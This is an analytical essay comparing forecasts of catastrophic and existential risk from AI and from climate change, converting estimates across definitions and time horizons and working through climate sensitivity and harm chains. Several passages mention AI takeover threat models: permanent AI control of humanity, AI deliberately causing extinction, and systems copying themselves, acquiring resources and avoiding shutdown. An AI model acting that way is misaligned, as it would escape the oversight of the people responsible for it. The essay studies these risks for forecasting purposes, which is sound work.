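Kemp and colleagues' definition allows "years or decades", which might cover such a case, though they do not say how many decades. A longer window also makes deaths harder to attribute, because billions of people will die of ordinary causes over 80 years and researchers would have to estimate how many would have died without the warming. A sudden jump in deaths over five years is much easier to recognise and explain. The short window makes forecasts easier to score, but it suits wars, pandemics and AI attacks better than it suits a slow deterioration in food,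 health and public order.

California's definition requires a single incident, so it can exclude AI harm that accumulates over many incidents. A model that helped with thousands of small frauds could cause more than $1 billion in total losses without any one fraud meeting the definition.

Counting deaths also leaves out a future in which AI permanently controls humanity but keeps people alive. Ord's definition includes this future, but it would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction in the XPT. This makes it hard to interpret the gap between Ord's 10 percent for AI and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, which is a factor of about 26. Hadshar notes that Ord's definition is strictly broader and that his horizon is 2120. If, hypothetically, people survived in half of the futures that Ord counts, the definition would explain a factor of two, leaving a factor of about 13 for the longer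 horizon and real disagreement.

The broader definition also adds somewhat to the climate risk. If warming led to a collapse from which 50 million survivors never recovered, it would meet Ord's definition but not the XPT's definition of extinction. Such a collapse would involve mass death, though, so it would probably meet the XPT's definition of catastrophe if it happened fast enough. Permanent AI control could happen without any deaths, so a definition based on deaths could exclude it however low the threshold.

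Economic thresholds can also miss this outcome, since GDP could keep growing under an AI that had taken control. Legal definitions of loss of control also differ. California requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, though they must separately report some kinds of deception by a model. The equivalent definition in the U.S. House of Representatives bill covers any loss of control of a frontier model.

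Kemp would separate questions about humanity's potential from the scientific study of extinction and global catastrophe. This would make forecasts clearer and let readers check them against events. It would also exclude disempowerment, one of the main outcomes that AI researchers worry about, while excluding much less on the climate side. An analyst who adopts his proposal for this comparison should therefore report disempowerment separately.

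### Whether expected loss avoids the problem

One reply is that nobody needs a threshold. An analyst could multiply every possible death toll by its probability and add up the results to get the expected number of deaths. This is equal to the area under the curve:

expected deaths = ∫ P(at least *n* deaths) d*n*, from *n* = 0 to 8 billion.

The hypothetical curves give about 57 million deaths for climate change and 120 million for AI. By this measure, the risk from AI is about twice as large, whatever threshold is chosen.

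The calculation needs the whole curve, however, and researchers know least about the part that affects the result most. In the example, disasters that kill at least a billion people contribute about three quarters of the expected deaths from climate change and more than nine tenths of those from AI. If an AI disaster could never kill more than a billion people, and all the probabilities up to that point stayed the same, the expected deaths from AI would fall below 30 million, about half the climate figure, and the ranking would reverse.

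Existing estimates give only a few points on the two curves. The XPT provides two for AI, and Metaculus provides two for each risk. To calculate expected deaths from these points, an analyst would have to guess most of each curve.

Expected deaths also leave out people who would have been born later. If those people matter too, extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills 99 percent of humanity and allows a recovery. If extinction would prevent 100 billion future lives, another invented number, counting them in the example adds about 1.1 billion expected lives lost for AI and 0.3 billion for climate change. The ratio of AI's total to climate change's then rises from about 2 to about 3.5. As the assumed number of future lives grows, this ratio approaches the ratio of the two extinction probabilities, which is a little under 4.

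The effect could be much larger with the Metaculus forecasts, in which the ratio of AI risk to climate risk is far higher for near-extinction than for a 10 percent fall in population. If near-extinction meant that humanity lost its future, giving enough weight to future generations would move the ratio of expected losses towards the ratio for near-extinction. Giving the future overwhelming weight therefore has almost the same effect as setting the threshold at extinction. Someone who cares only about people alive today does not have this reason to focus on the most extreme outcomes.

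Permanent AI control of humanity might not kill anyone, so it has to be valued separately from expected deaths. One person may think it as bad as extinction, another a tenth as bad, and a third no loss at all if people live well. The same probability of AI control would then add very different amounts to the expected loss. An analyst can leave that judgement to readers by publishing the probabilities for several death tolls and listing the probability of AI control separately.

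## Time horizons and the timing of each risk

An analyst can compare estimates with different horizons by converting each into a hazard rate, the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call the hazard rate *h* and assume that it never changes. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − *h*, the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *h*)^*T*, and the probability of a catastrophe within *T* years is

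P = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

Ord's 10 percent for AI over 100 years gives

h = 1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/100) = 0.00105, or about 0.105 percent a year.

Over 30 years, the same rate gives

P = 1 − (1 − 0.00105)^30 = 0.031, or about 3.1 percent.

This is slightly more than three tenths of 10 percent, because later years add risk only if no catastrophe has happened by then. When the probabilities are small, dividing the risk evenly across the years gives nearly the same answer.

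Hadshar lists estimates of existential or extinction risk from AI that have different end dates. For example, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk at 5 percent by 2070. The table converts four of the estimates to common dates, counting each from 2022, the year of the XPT.

| Estimate | As published | Yearly rate, if constant | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | 0.14% | 0.38% |
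| XPT AI experts | 3% by 2100 | 0.039% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Carlsmith | 5% by 2070 | 0.107% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Ord | 10% by 2120 | 0.107% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates match when converted to a common horizon, although Ord's original figure is twice as high. The same conversion narrows the gap between Ord and the superforecasters only from a factor of 26 to 21, so most of that gap must come from the broader outcome Ord considers or from real disagreement.

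### Why a constant rate misleads

The XPT participants also forecast the risk by 2050, which provides a test of the conversion. The AI experts gave a 1.1 percent chance of extinction by 2050, exactly what the constant rate predicts. The superforecasters gave 0.03 percent, less than a quarter of the prediction for their group.

For a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity, the superforecasters' medians were 0.01 percent by 2030, 0.73 percent by 2050 and 2.13 percent by 2100. The yearly rate within each interval comes from dividing the chance of reaching its end without a catastrophe by the chance of reaching its start:

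2022–2030: 1 − 0.9999^(1/8) = 0.001% a year

2030–2050: 1 − (0.9927 ÷ 0.9999)^(1/20) = 0.036% a year

2050–2100: 1 − (0.9787 ÷ 0.9927)^(1/50) = 0.028% a year.

The rate rises almost thirtyfold after 2030 and then falls by about a fifth. If the rate were constant, the superforecasters' figure for 2100 would imply a 0.22 percent risk by 2030, which is 22 times their actual forecast.

Newer forecasts follow the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of experts questioned in May and June 2026 and from four leading AI models questioned in September. The experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The AI models' median forecasts for the same dates were 0.47, 6 and 12.3 percent.

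| Implied yearly rate of AI catastrophe | To 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.067% | 0.086% | 0.062% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |

All four rows peak between 2030 and 2050, as one would expect of a danger that comes from a new technology. The risk is tiny before the technology exists, high while people are learning to control it, and lower afterwards if they succeed.

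A forecaster's estimate of the annual risk can also fall while the true risk stays constant, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 2 percent risk every year and that it carries none. The average rate is 1 percent in the first year. After 50 years without a catastrophe, the zero-risk case looks more likely and the average has dropped to about 0.5 percent. This forecaster's probability of a catastrophe within a century is 43 percent, whereas a constant 1 percent a year would give 63 percent. Extending a short-run estimate at a constant rate therefore tends to exaggerate the long-run risk when the forecaster is unsure of the true rate.

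### How climate harm builds up

The yearly risk from climate change should keep growing for as long as emissions continue, because warming depends on the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, which adds nearly 0.02°C. When net emissions reach zero, the temperature should roughly stop rising, but it will not fall back for centuries unless people remove carbon dioxide from the air. The risk should therefore stay high for a long time after emissions stop, unless people adapt.

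The comparison with AI can change considerably if the yearly risk from climate change grows over time. As an illustration, if Ord's 0.1 percent climate risk over a century came from a yearly rate that starts at zero and rises in a straight line, the accumulated risk would grow with the square of the elapsed time. The first 30 years would then contain only 9 percent of the century's total, or a risk of 0.009 percent. If the AI risk is spread evenly, it is about 350 times the climate risk over those 30 years, compared with 100 times over the whole century. If the AI risk instead peaked before 2050, the gap would be even wider in the early decades and narrower later.

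Some climate damage also becomes unavoidable long before anyone suffers from it. Ice sheets take centuries to melt in response to warming. The same 2021 assessment projects that the sea will rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years even if warming stops at 1.5°C. Power stations and buildings cause a similar but shorter delay, because owners who have paid for them have a reason to keep using them for decades.

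A forecast of deaths by 2100 omits all later harm, including harm from emissions made this century. An analyst could include that harm by estimating when a catastrophe becomes unavoidable instead of when it happens, but that is much harder to judge. For example, a rise in sea level that nobody can now prevent would not necessarily cause mass death, because people in 2300 may be able to move their cities or cool the planet.

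### A dispute partly about dates

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied the timing of AI risk by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the participants read, forecast and argued with one another. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this, and the concerned participants 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

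Rosenberg and colleagues asked sceptics and concerned participants how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps either the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.1 percent at the start to 0.12 percent at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent.

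The participants also forecast a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, a 50 percent fall in population, or average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The sceptics put the probability of such an outcome in the next 1,000 years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in *#200*, an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that both groups were concerned but had "strong disagreements about the timing of that concern".

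However, both the time horizon and the outcome differ between those pairs of numbers. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the wider set of outcomes by 2100, so the effects of the two changes can be separated.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 points |
| Wider set of outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 points |
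| Wider set of outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |

Measured by the ratio between the two groups' estimates, most of the agreement comes from the wider definition rather than the change in horizon. The wider definition raises the sceptics' estimate from 0.12 to 7.6 percent because they think AI could kill a great many people, or make life much worse, without ending humanity. They put the chance of a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI at 4 percent, compared with the concerned group's 2 percent. But the groups still disagree about the chance of an AI deliberately causing human extinction before 2100, which the sceptics put at 0.02 percent and the concerned group at 12 percent.

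Measured in percentage points, the wider definition *increases* the disagreement and the longer horizon does all the work of reducing it. The concerned group placed nearly all its risk before 2100, with only 3 percent for the following century and 1 percent for the eight centuries after that. The sceptics gave 12 and 20 percent for the same periods. (As separate medians, their figures for the three periods add up to almost 40 percent, not 30.)

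A survey of XPT participants after the tournament provides cleaner evidence, because it kept roughly the same outcome, human extinction, and changed the dates. Among those who replied, superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent and AI experts put it at 2 percent, a ratio of about nine. Hadshar reports that both groups were also told to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters then gave 1 percent for extinction by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, and the experts gave 6 and 7 percent. The ratio falls to six for 2100 and a little over two for 2200. Much of this dispute about extinction is therefore about dates. However, these superforecasters were less sceptical than the 11 people in the 2023 project, so we cannot infer from their answers that the wider gap there would close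 in the same way.

The sceptics in the 2023 project gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work, and the concerned group gave 88 percent. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen. They argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

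### What an earlier arrival changes

Forecast dates for advanced AI have changed quickly since then. The AI Futures Project forecasts AI development and publishes regular updates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August update changed little. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

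Their main evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had historically, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the rate of improvement to about 1.7 times the historical one. Under the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 percent.

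The estimate has a wide margin. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the update, reports that METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how difficult the tests were assumed to be. METR also concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the change, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version. The forecast does not depend entirely on further acceleration, because Lifland and colleagues still projected a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 when they extended the recent pace of progress.

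Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI, defined by its performance on non-physical work, would exist before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Both groups' recent records are a reason to discount these dates somewhat. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. However, he scored predictions of progress, and forecasters who misjudge how fast AI will advance can still be right about how dangerous it is.

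If advanced AI arrives earlier, the risk of catastrophe by 2050 rises more than the risk over all time. Suppose advanced AI is certain to arrive eventually and carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, which would follow soon after arrival. The expert panel's dates imply a 40 percent chance of arrival by 2050 (half of 80 percent), so the risk by 2050 is 4 percent. Earlier dates would raise that figure, but the risk over all time would stay at 10 percent.

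| Risk of AI catastrophe (hypothetical) | Expert panel's dates | Certain arrival by 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 0.4 × 10% = 4% | 10% |
| By 2100 | 0.8 × 10% = 8% | 10% |
| Over all time | 10% | 10% |

Moving the date earlier multiplies the AI risk before 2050 by 2.5 and the AI risk before 2100 by 1.25, but leaves the total over all time unchanged. If climate risk stayed the same, the ratio of AI risk to climate risk would change by the same factors. A comparison for the period before 2050 therefore needs a much more accurate forecast of AI progress than a comparison for all time.

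The total would also rise if haste made the technology more dangerous. Lifland and colleagues think it would, writing that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. If the 10 percent in the example rose to 15 percent, the risk would be 15 percent on every horizon.

### Discounting and the time left to learn

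Whether a catastrophe in 2050 is worse than an equally deadly one in 2100 depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which an analyst reduces the weight of harm for each year of delay. In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent a year for the passage of time itself. The climate economist William Nordhaus used 1.5 percent. At Nordhaus's rate, the catastrophe in 2100 has less than half the weight of the one in 2050, because 1.015^50 is about 2.1. At Stern's rate, it has about 5 percent less weight. Stern justified his rate by the chance that humanity would not survive to see the later years, and the rate is almost the same as the yearly risk implied by Ord's estimate for AI.

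Economists usually discount future losses further because they expect future people to be richer, so losing a dollar will hurt them less. This reason does not apply to deaths, and it is weak even for financial losses if the catastrophe would make those people poor.

Discounting affects the comparison in two opposing ways. It strengthens the case for attention to AI, because most forecasts place more of the AI risk in the next few decades, while climate harm is still building up. But it also gives less weight to future generations, which weakens the case for focusing on extinction, where estimated AI risk most exceeds estimated climate risk. At an annual discount rate of 1.5 percent, all future years together count for about as much as 67 present ones, however long humanity might last, compared with about 1,000 at a rate of 0.1 percent.

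A later danger also leaves more time to learn about it. Governments can adjust their emissions cuts as new temperature measurements come in, but they cannot easily undo warming that has already happened. Waiting until 2050 to learn more would therefore be worse than cutting emissions now.

With AI, the evidence may come too late or fail to settle the argument. Participants in the 2023 project looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. A positive finding would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close, on average, only about 1.2 points of a typical 22.7-point gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant.

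How people respond to early evidence can still change the risk. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the project said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4. There will be centuries for more such responses if the median sceptic's date of 2450 is right, but if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, developers will have superhuman AI researchers about three years before the 2030 questions are due to be answered.

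## The chain from emissions to mass death

For warming to kill a tenth of humanity, people would have to emit a great deal of carbon, and the climate would have to respond strongly. The heat would then have to damage harvests and health so badly that trade, aid and governments could not cope. For an existential catastrophe, the survivors would also have to fail to recover. Scientists can measure or model the first few steps of this chain, but estimates of how likely the later steps are rest mostly on judgement.

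### Emissions under present policies

Measurements of past emissions have a margin of error of about 9 percent. According to the UN summary on Desdemona Despair, emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. The 2025 total was very slightly lower than the 2024 total, by far less than the margin of error. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the UN report, attributes the dip to land-use emissions, which fluctuate from year to year. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still rising.

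Modellers project future emissions by assuming a set of policies, then calculate the warming that would follow. On this basis, the UN's October 2026 report projects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C under countries' pledges. Rogelj puts the figure at 2.1°C if countries also meet their net-zero targets. He describes the outlook as worse than the year before, mainly because the United States has rolled back climate policies. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had projected 2.3–2.5°C under the pledges. Projected warming has still fallen over the longer term. The projection for current policies was 3.1°C in the 2024 edition, and Dawn reports that the world was heading for about 4°C when countries signed the Paris Agreement a decade ago.

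Recent editions of the UN report have projected levels that warming has a 66 percent chance of staying below. The 2.8°C figure is best read the same way, so the middle estimate is lower. According to Carrier Management (2026), a separate UN report on overshoot, published in September, put warming under current policies at roughly 2.6°C. That is compatible with the 2.8°C figure if 2.6°C is the middle estimate.

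### Why extreme warming came to look less likely

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 3.9 extra watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet then warms until it sheds that much more heat into space. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming, is

sensitivity = −F ÷ λ,

where F is the 3.9 watts and λ is the change in the planet's heat balance for each degree of warming. It is negative because a warmer planet sheds more heat. With no feedbacks, the result would be about 1.2°C, as Ord notes. Water vapour and clouds make it harder for heat to escape, which moves λ closer to zero and raises the sensitivity. If λ is −1.3, the sensitivity is 3°C. If it is −0.78, the sensitivity is 5°C. A modest uncertainty about clouds therefore becomes a large uncertainty about extreme warming.

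In 2021, the UN climate panel narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. Both ranges leave roughly a 1 in 6 chance of a value above the upper limit, so the level with that chance of being exceeded fell by 0.5°C.

The other change was in the emissions that scientists consider realistic. Under the highest of the four standard pathways, known as RCP 8.5, carbon dioxide would reach about 936 parts per million in 2100, compared with 280 before industrialisation. Under the second-lowest pathway it would reach about 538. Each doubling adds one full dose of the sensitivity, so the eventual warming from carbon dioxide is

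warming = sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ 280).

| Carbon dioxide in 2100 | Eventual warming, old upper limit (4.5°C) | Eventual warming, new upper limit (4°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 936 parts per million | 7.8°C | 7.0°C |
| 538 parts per million | 4.2°C | 3.8°C |

In the table, switching to the lower emissions pathway reduces warming by more than 3°C, while switching to the lower climate sensitivity reduces it by less than 1°C. Most of the reduction in extreme warming therefore comes from the emissions pathway. This makes it less secure than a reduction from lower climate sensitivity would be, because governments can reverse climate policies.

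### The actuaries' case for a more sensitive climate

In *Parasol Lost*, Trust and colleagues argue that the true sensitivity is near the top of the panel's range and might exceed 4°C. They base this partly on aerosols, the tiny particles in air pollution that reflect sunlight and help clouds form. They estimate that aerosols are offsetting about 0.5°C of warming, and argue that cleaner fuels are now removing this protection.

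Aerosols affect the estimate of sensitivity because they offset some of the heat trapped by greenhouse gases. If they have offset more than scientists thought, a smaller net push produced the warming that people have measured, and the climate must be more sensitive. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Trust and colleagues cite a figure for greenhouse gases equivalent to 534 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which traps about 3.7 watts per square metre. The planet has warmed by about 1.4°C, and about 1.2 watts are still going into heating the oceans, melting ice and warming the land and air. If aerosols reflect 0.5 watts,

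sensitivity = 3.9 × 1.4 ÷ (3.7 − 0.5 − 1.2) = 2.7°C.

If they reflect 1.5 watts,

sensitivity = 3.9 × 1.4 ÷ (3.7 − 1.5 − 1.2) = 5.5°C.

Both aerosol values are within the range that the UN climate panel considers plausible, so the temperature record can't settle the question alone. Trust and colleagues add three kinds of evidence:

- Satellites show that the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the heat coming in and going out, has about doubled this century. That is faster than most climate models predicted.
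- Some studies of ancient climates point to a high sensitivity. James Hansen and colleagues, for example, estimate 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C, from ice-age cycles.
- Warming has sped up from about 0.18°C a decade to 0.27°C.

A technical appendix, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Scientific Evidence on Climate Sensitivity* (2026), is more cautious than the main report. It includes a study that infers a sensitivity of only 2.0–2.4°C from temperature and ocean data, and another suggesting that aerosols cool the planet about half as much as models simulate. Its firmest conclusion is that values below 2.5°C are hard to reconcile with the evidence. It says that whether the true value is near 3°C or substantially higher "remains uncertain". Ruling out a very low sensitivity also supports the case for catastrophic risk less than it may appear to, because that risk depends on the chance of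 a very high sensitivity.

Trust and colleagues' forecast that warming will probably pass 2°C before 2050 is better supported, because it requires only that warming continue at its present rate. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025, rising by 0.27°C a decade. At that rate, warming would reach 2°C in about 2048.

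### What climate scientists have found since

Later studies disagree about how much the satellite evidence implies. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) compared the satellite record with 239 runs of 30 climate models. Design errors make many models gain or lose energy, in some cases by several watts per square metre, which is more than the imbalance itself. The study measured this false gain or loss in runs with no human influence and subtracted it.

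After the correction, every yearly imbalance that satellites had observed fell within the models' range, including the 2023 record. Of the 30 models, 13 matched the observed average for 2001–2025. The models tended to underestimate how fast the imbalance was growing, but the discrepancy was only just within the margin of error. Models with a sensitivity of 3 to 5°C fitted best. This weakens the claim that the models have failed, but a sensitivity above 4°C remains quite possible.

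The transient climate response is how much the planet has warmed by the time carbon dioxide has doubled after a gradual rise. It is a better guide to this century than the eventual warming, because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm fully. The UN climate panel's best estimate is 1.8°C, with a 90 percent range of 1.2–2.4°C. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues checked whether the record warmth of 2023 and 2024 should raise the estimate, and also got about 1.8°C.

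A team at ETH Zurich reached a higher figure. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) explain that earlier attempts to grade climate models by past temperatures had pointed to a low response. *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say* (Aris, 2026) describes how the team removed natural variation from the record and found that this variation had held warming down between 1981 and 2014, the period that earlier studies used. Those studies had therefore compared the models with unusually cool decades, which made some models seem too hot. The team also graded the models by satellite measurements of incoming and outgoing radiation. The models that passed both tests gave a response of 1.9–2.6°C, with a best estimate of 2.25°C, 25 percent above the panel's.

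The scientists Aris quotes mostly liked the method. Drew Shindell of Duke University welcomed the removal of natural variation but was not yet convinced that radiation trends are a good test of a model. Steven Sherwood of the University of New South Wales called the conclusion plausible and expected the recent heat to raise estimates whatever the method. Gergana Gyuleva, who led the study, said it needed confirmation from other evidence.

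These results can be turned into a chance of passing 4°C. Assume that current policies continue, that warming by 2100 scales with the transient response, and that it follows a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a scale of ratios. The panel's upper limit of 2.4°C is a third above its best estimate, which gives the curve a width of ln(2.4 ÷ 1.8) ÷ 1.645 = 0.175. With a middle estimate of *m* degrees,

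P(more than 4°C) = P(Z > ln(4 ÷ m) ÷ 0.175),

where Z is a standard normal variable. For *m* = 2.6°C, the chance is 0.7 percent, in line with RAND's figure of less than 1 percent. The same curve gives a 66 percent chance of staying below 2.8°C, which agrees with the UN report. If the middle estimate is 25 percent higher, at 3.25°C, the chance of passing 4°C jumps to about 12 percent.

That jump follows from assuming that the uncertainty stays as wide as before in proportion to the middle estimate. The ETH range is narrower, and if it too is a 90 percent range, the chance is only about 1 percent. A higher middle estimate makes extreme warming more likely while a narrower range makes it less likely, so readers can't tell from a headline about "25 percent more warming" how much the extreme risk has grown. Neither calculation allows for governments changing their policies.

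### Tipping points

A tipping point could add to the warming. Trust and colleagues cite an estimate that the Amazon rainforest, tropical peatlands and mangroves store 220 billion tonnes of carbon. If all of it entered the atmosphere, it would form about 800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and add roughly 0.4°C. That would be a disaster, but it would not turn 3°C of warming into 6°C. Frozen ground in the Arctic holds much more carbon, but *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum, 2024) cites researchers who consider rapid warming from its thaw unlikely.

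Other tipping points would do great damage without changing the global average temperature much. The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north, and its collapse would shift rainfall around the world and make it much harder to grow wheat and maize. In a 2022 review, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the most likely threshold for a collapse at about 4°C of warming, but thought it could be as low as 1.4°C or as high as 8°C. They drew on models, past climates and expert judgement, and the range is so wide that estimating the risk of collapse still depends mostly on judgement.

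One collapse could also help trigger another. Trust and colleagues worry that after a cascade of collapses, even very large emissions cuts might no longer stabilise the climate. They do not estimate the probability of this.

### Damage to food and health

Economic models of climate damage disagree far more than climate models do. In William Nordhaus's 2016 model, 4°C of warming reduces economic output by about 4 percent (0.236 percent times the square of the warming in degrees Celsius). Trust and colleagues reproduce a curve, based on work by the economist Steve Keen, in which the same warming reduces output by close to 100 percent.

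Their complaint about Nordhaus is reasonable, because one of his early methods left out nearly 90 percent of the economy on the assumption that climate change would not affect people who work indoors. The steeper curve comes from a reverse stress test, in which an insurer imagines going bankrupt and works back to what could cause it. Keen assumes that people cannot adapt beyond a certain temperature and draws a curve that reaches total loss at that point. Since the curve assumes ruin, it is not evidence for it. It may help a government prepare for the worst, but it does not show how likely the worst is.

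The best-known estimate of deaths in the billions is similarly limited, since it gives the deaths that might follow extreme warming but not the probability of that warming. In 2023 Catherine Richards, Hannes Gauch and Julian Allwood simulated "runaway" warming with a more detailed version of World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. In their simulation, about 6 billion people starved by 2100. They considered warming of more than 8°C from climate feedbacks, or about 12°C if people quickly burned all available fossil fuels. On the curve used above, warming of 8°C by 2100 has practically no chance under current policies, though the curve leaves out unknown feedbacks.

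The simulation also keeps cropland fixed, so farmers cannot start growing food in places that used to be too cold. Critics object that this exaggerates the deaths, and it does, though it is less clear by how much. Much of the newly warm land in the north has poor soil, and farmers would need years to clear it and build roads and storage. Over several decades they could do much of this, and also switch crops and breed varieties that tolerate heat. The 6 billion figure is better treated as the result of very extreme warming with little adaptation than as a forecast.

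Heat can also kill directly when air is so hot and humid that sweating no longer cools the body. Kemp and colleagues report that about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million now, mostly in the Sahara. That projection assumes high emissions and rapid population growth. Many people already live in very hot places with air conditioning, so the number of deaths would depend on wealth and electricity as well as temperature.

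### Conflict, mass death and recovery

Even a very large loss of crops need not starve hundreds of millions of people. Farm animals eat about a third of the calories in the world's harvest, and people could eat much of that instead. Whether they would get it depends on prices, trade and governments. Export bans by a few large producers could cause hunger in importing countries even if the world still had enough food.

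The available probabilities for conflict come from expert judgment. In a 2019 study led by Katharine Mach, 11 specialists estimated that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 percent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They put the chance that climate would substantially increase that risk at 13 percent for about 2°C of warming and 26 percent for about 4°C. Nobody has data on the simultaneous failure of many states, which would be far more severe than a substantial increase in civil war.

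The death of a tenth of humanity within five years would also be far outside modern experience. The Chinese famine of 1959–61, the deadliest on record, killed 15 to 45 million people, or at most about 1.5 percent of the world's population. Government policy was a major cause, and the government kept exporting grain while people starved.

There is even less evidence about whether survivors would ever recover, because the situation has never occurred, so any probability for this step is a judgement. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people, but other regions were still functioning and the climate had not changed permanently.

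### A worked example

The table follows one route to a global catastrophe. The first probability is a rounded version of the estimate above. **The other three are invented for illustration.**

| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Probability | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Warming passes 4°C by 2100 | 1% | Climate models, with policies held fixed |
| Harvests fall further than stocks and normal trade can cover | 30% | Crop models and judgement |
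| Conflict and state failure keep food from the people who need it | 20% | Judgement |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | Judgement |

The product is

0.01 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.00012, or 0.012 percent.

Raising the probability of warming from 1 percent to the 12 percent in the more pessimistic calculation raises the result twelvefold, to about 0.14 percent. If the probability of warming stays at 1 percent and the two social steps change instead, the result is 0.00075 percent when both are 5 percent. When both are 60 percent, it is 0.11 percent, which is 144 times as high.

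The social steps could vary less than this, since the limits of 5 and 60 percent are invented too. But climate scientists can use satellite and thermometer data to argue about the first step. People who disagree about whether the chance of state failure is 5 or 60 percent have no comparable evidence to settle the question, and better climate models would leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

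The example also counts only catastrophes caused by warming above 4°C, which is unlikely. On the same warming curve, the chance of ending up between 2 and 4°C is about 93 percent. If that much warming had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a global catastrophe, it would add 0.093 percentage points to the total risk, nearly eight times as much as warming above 4°C adds. Moderate warming would add less than extreme warming only if it were at least 90 times less likely to lead to catastrophe. Analysts who study only warming above 4°C could therefore miss most of the risk.

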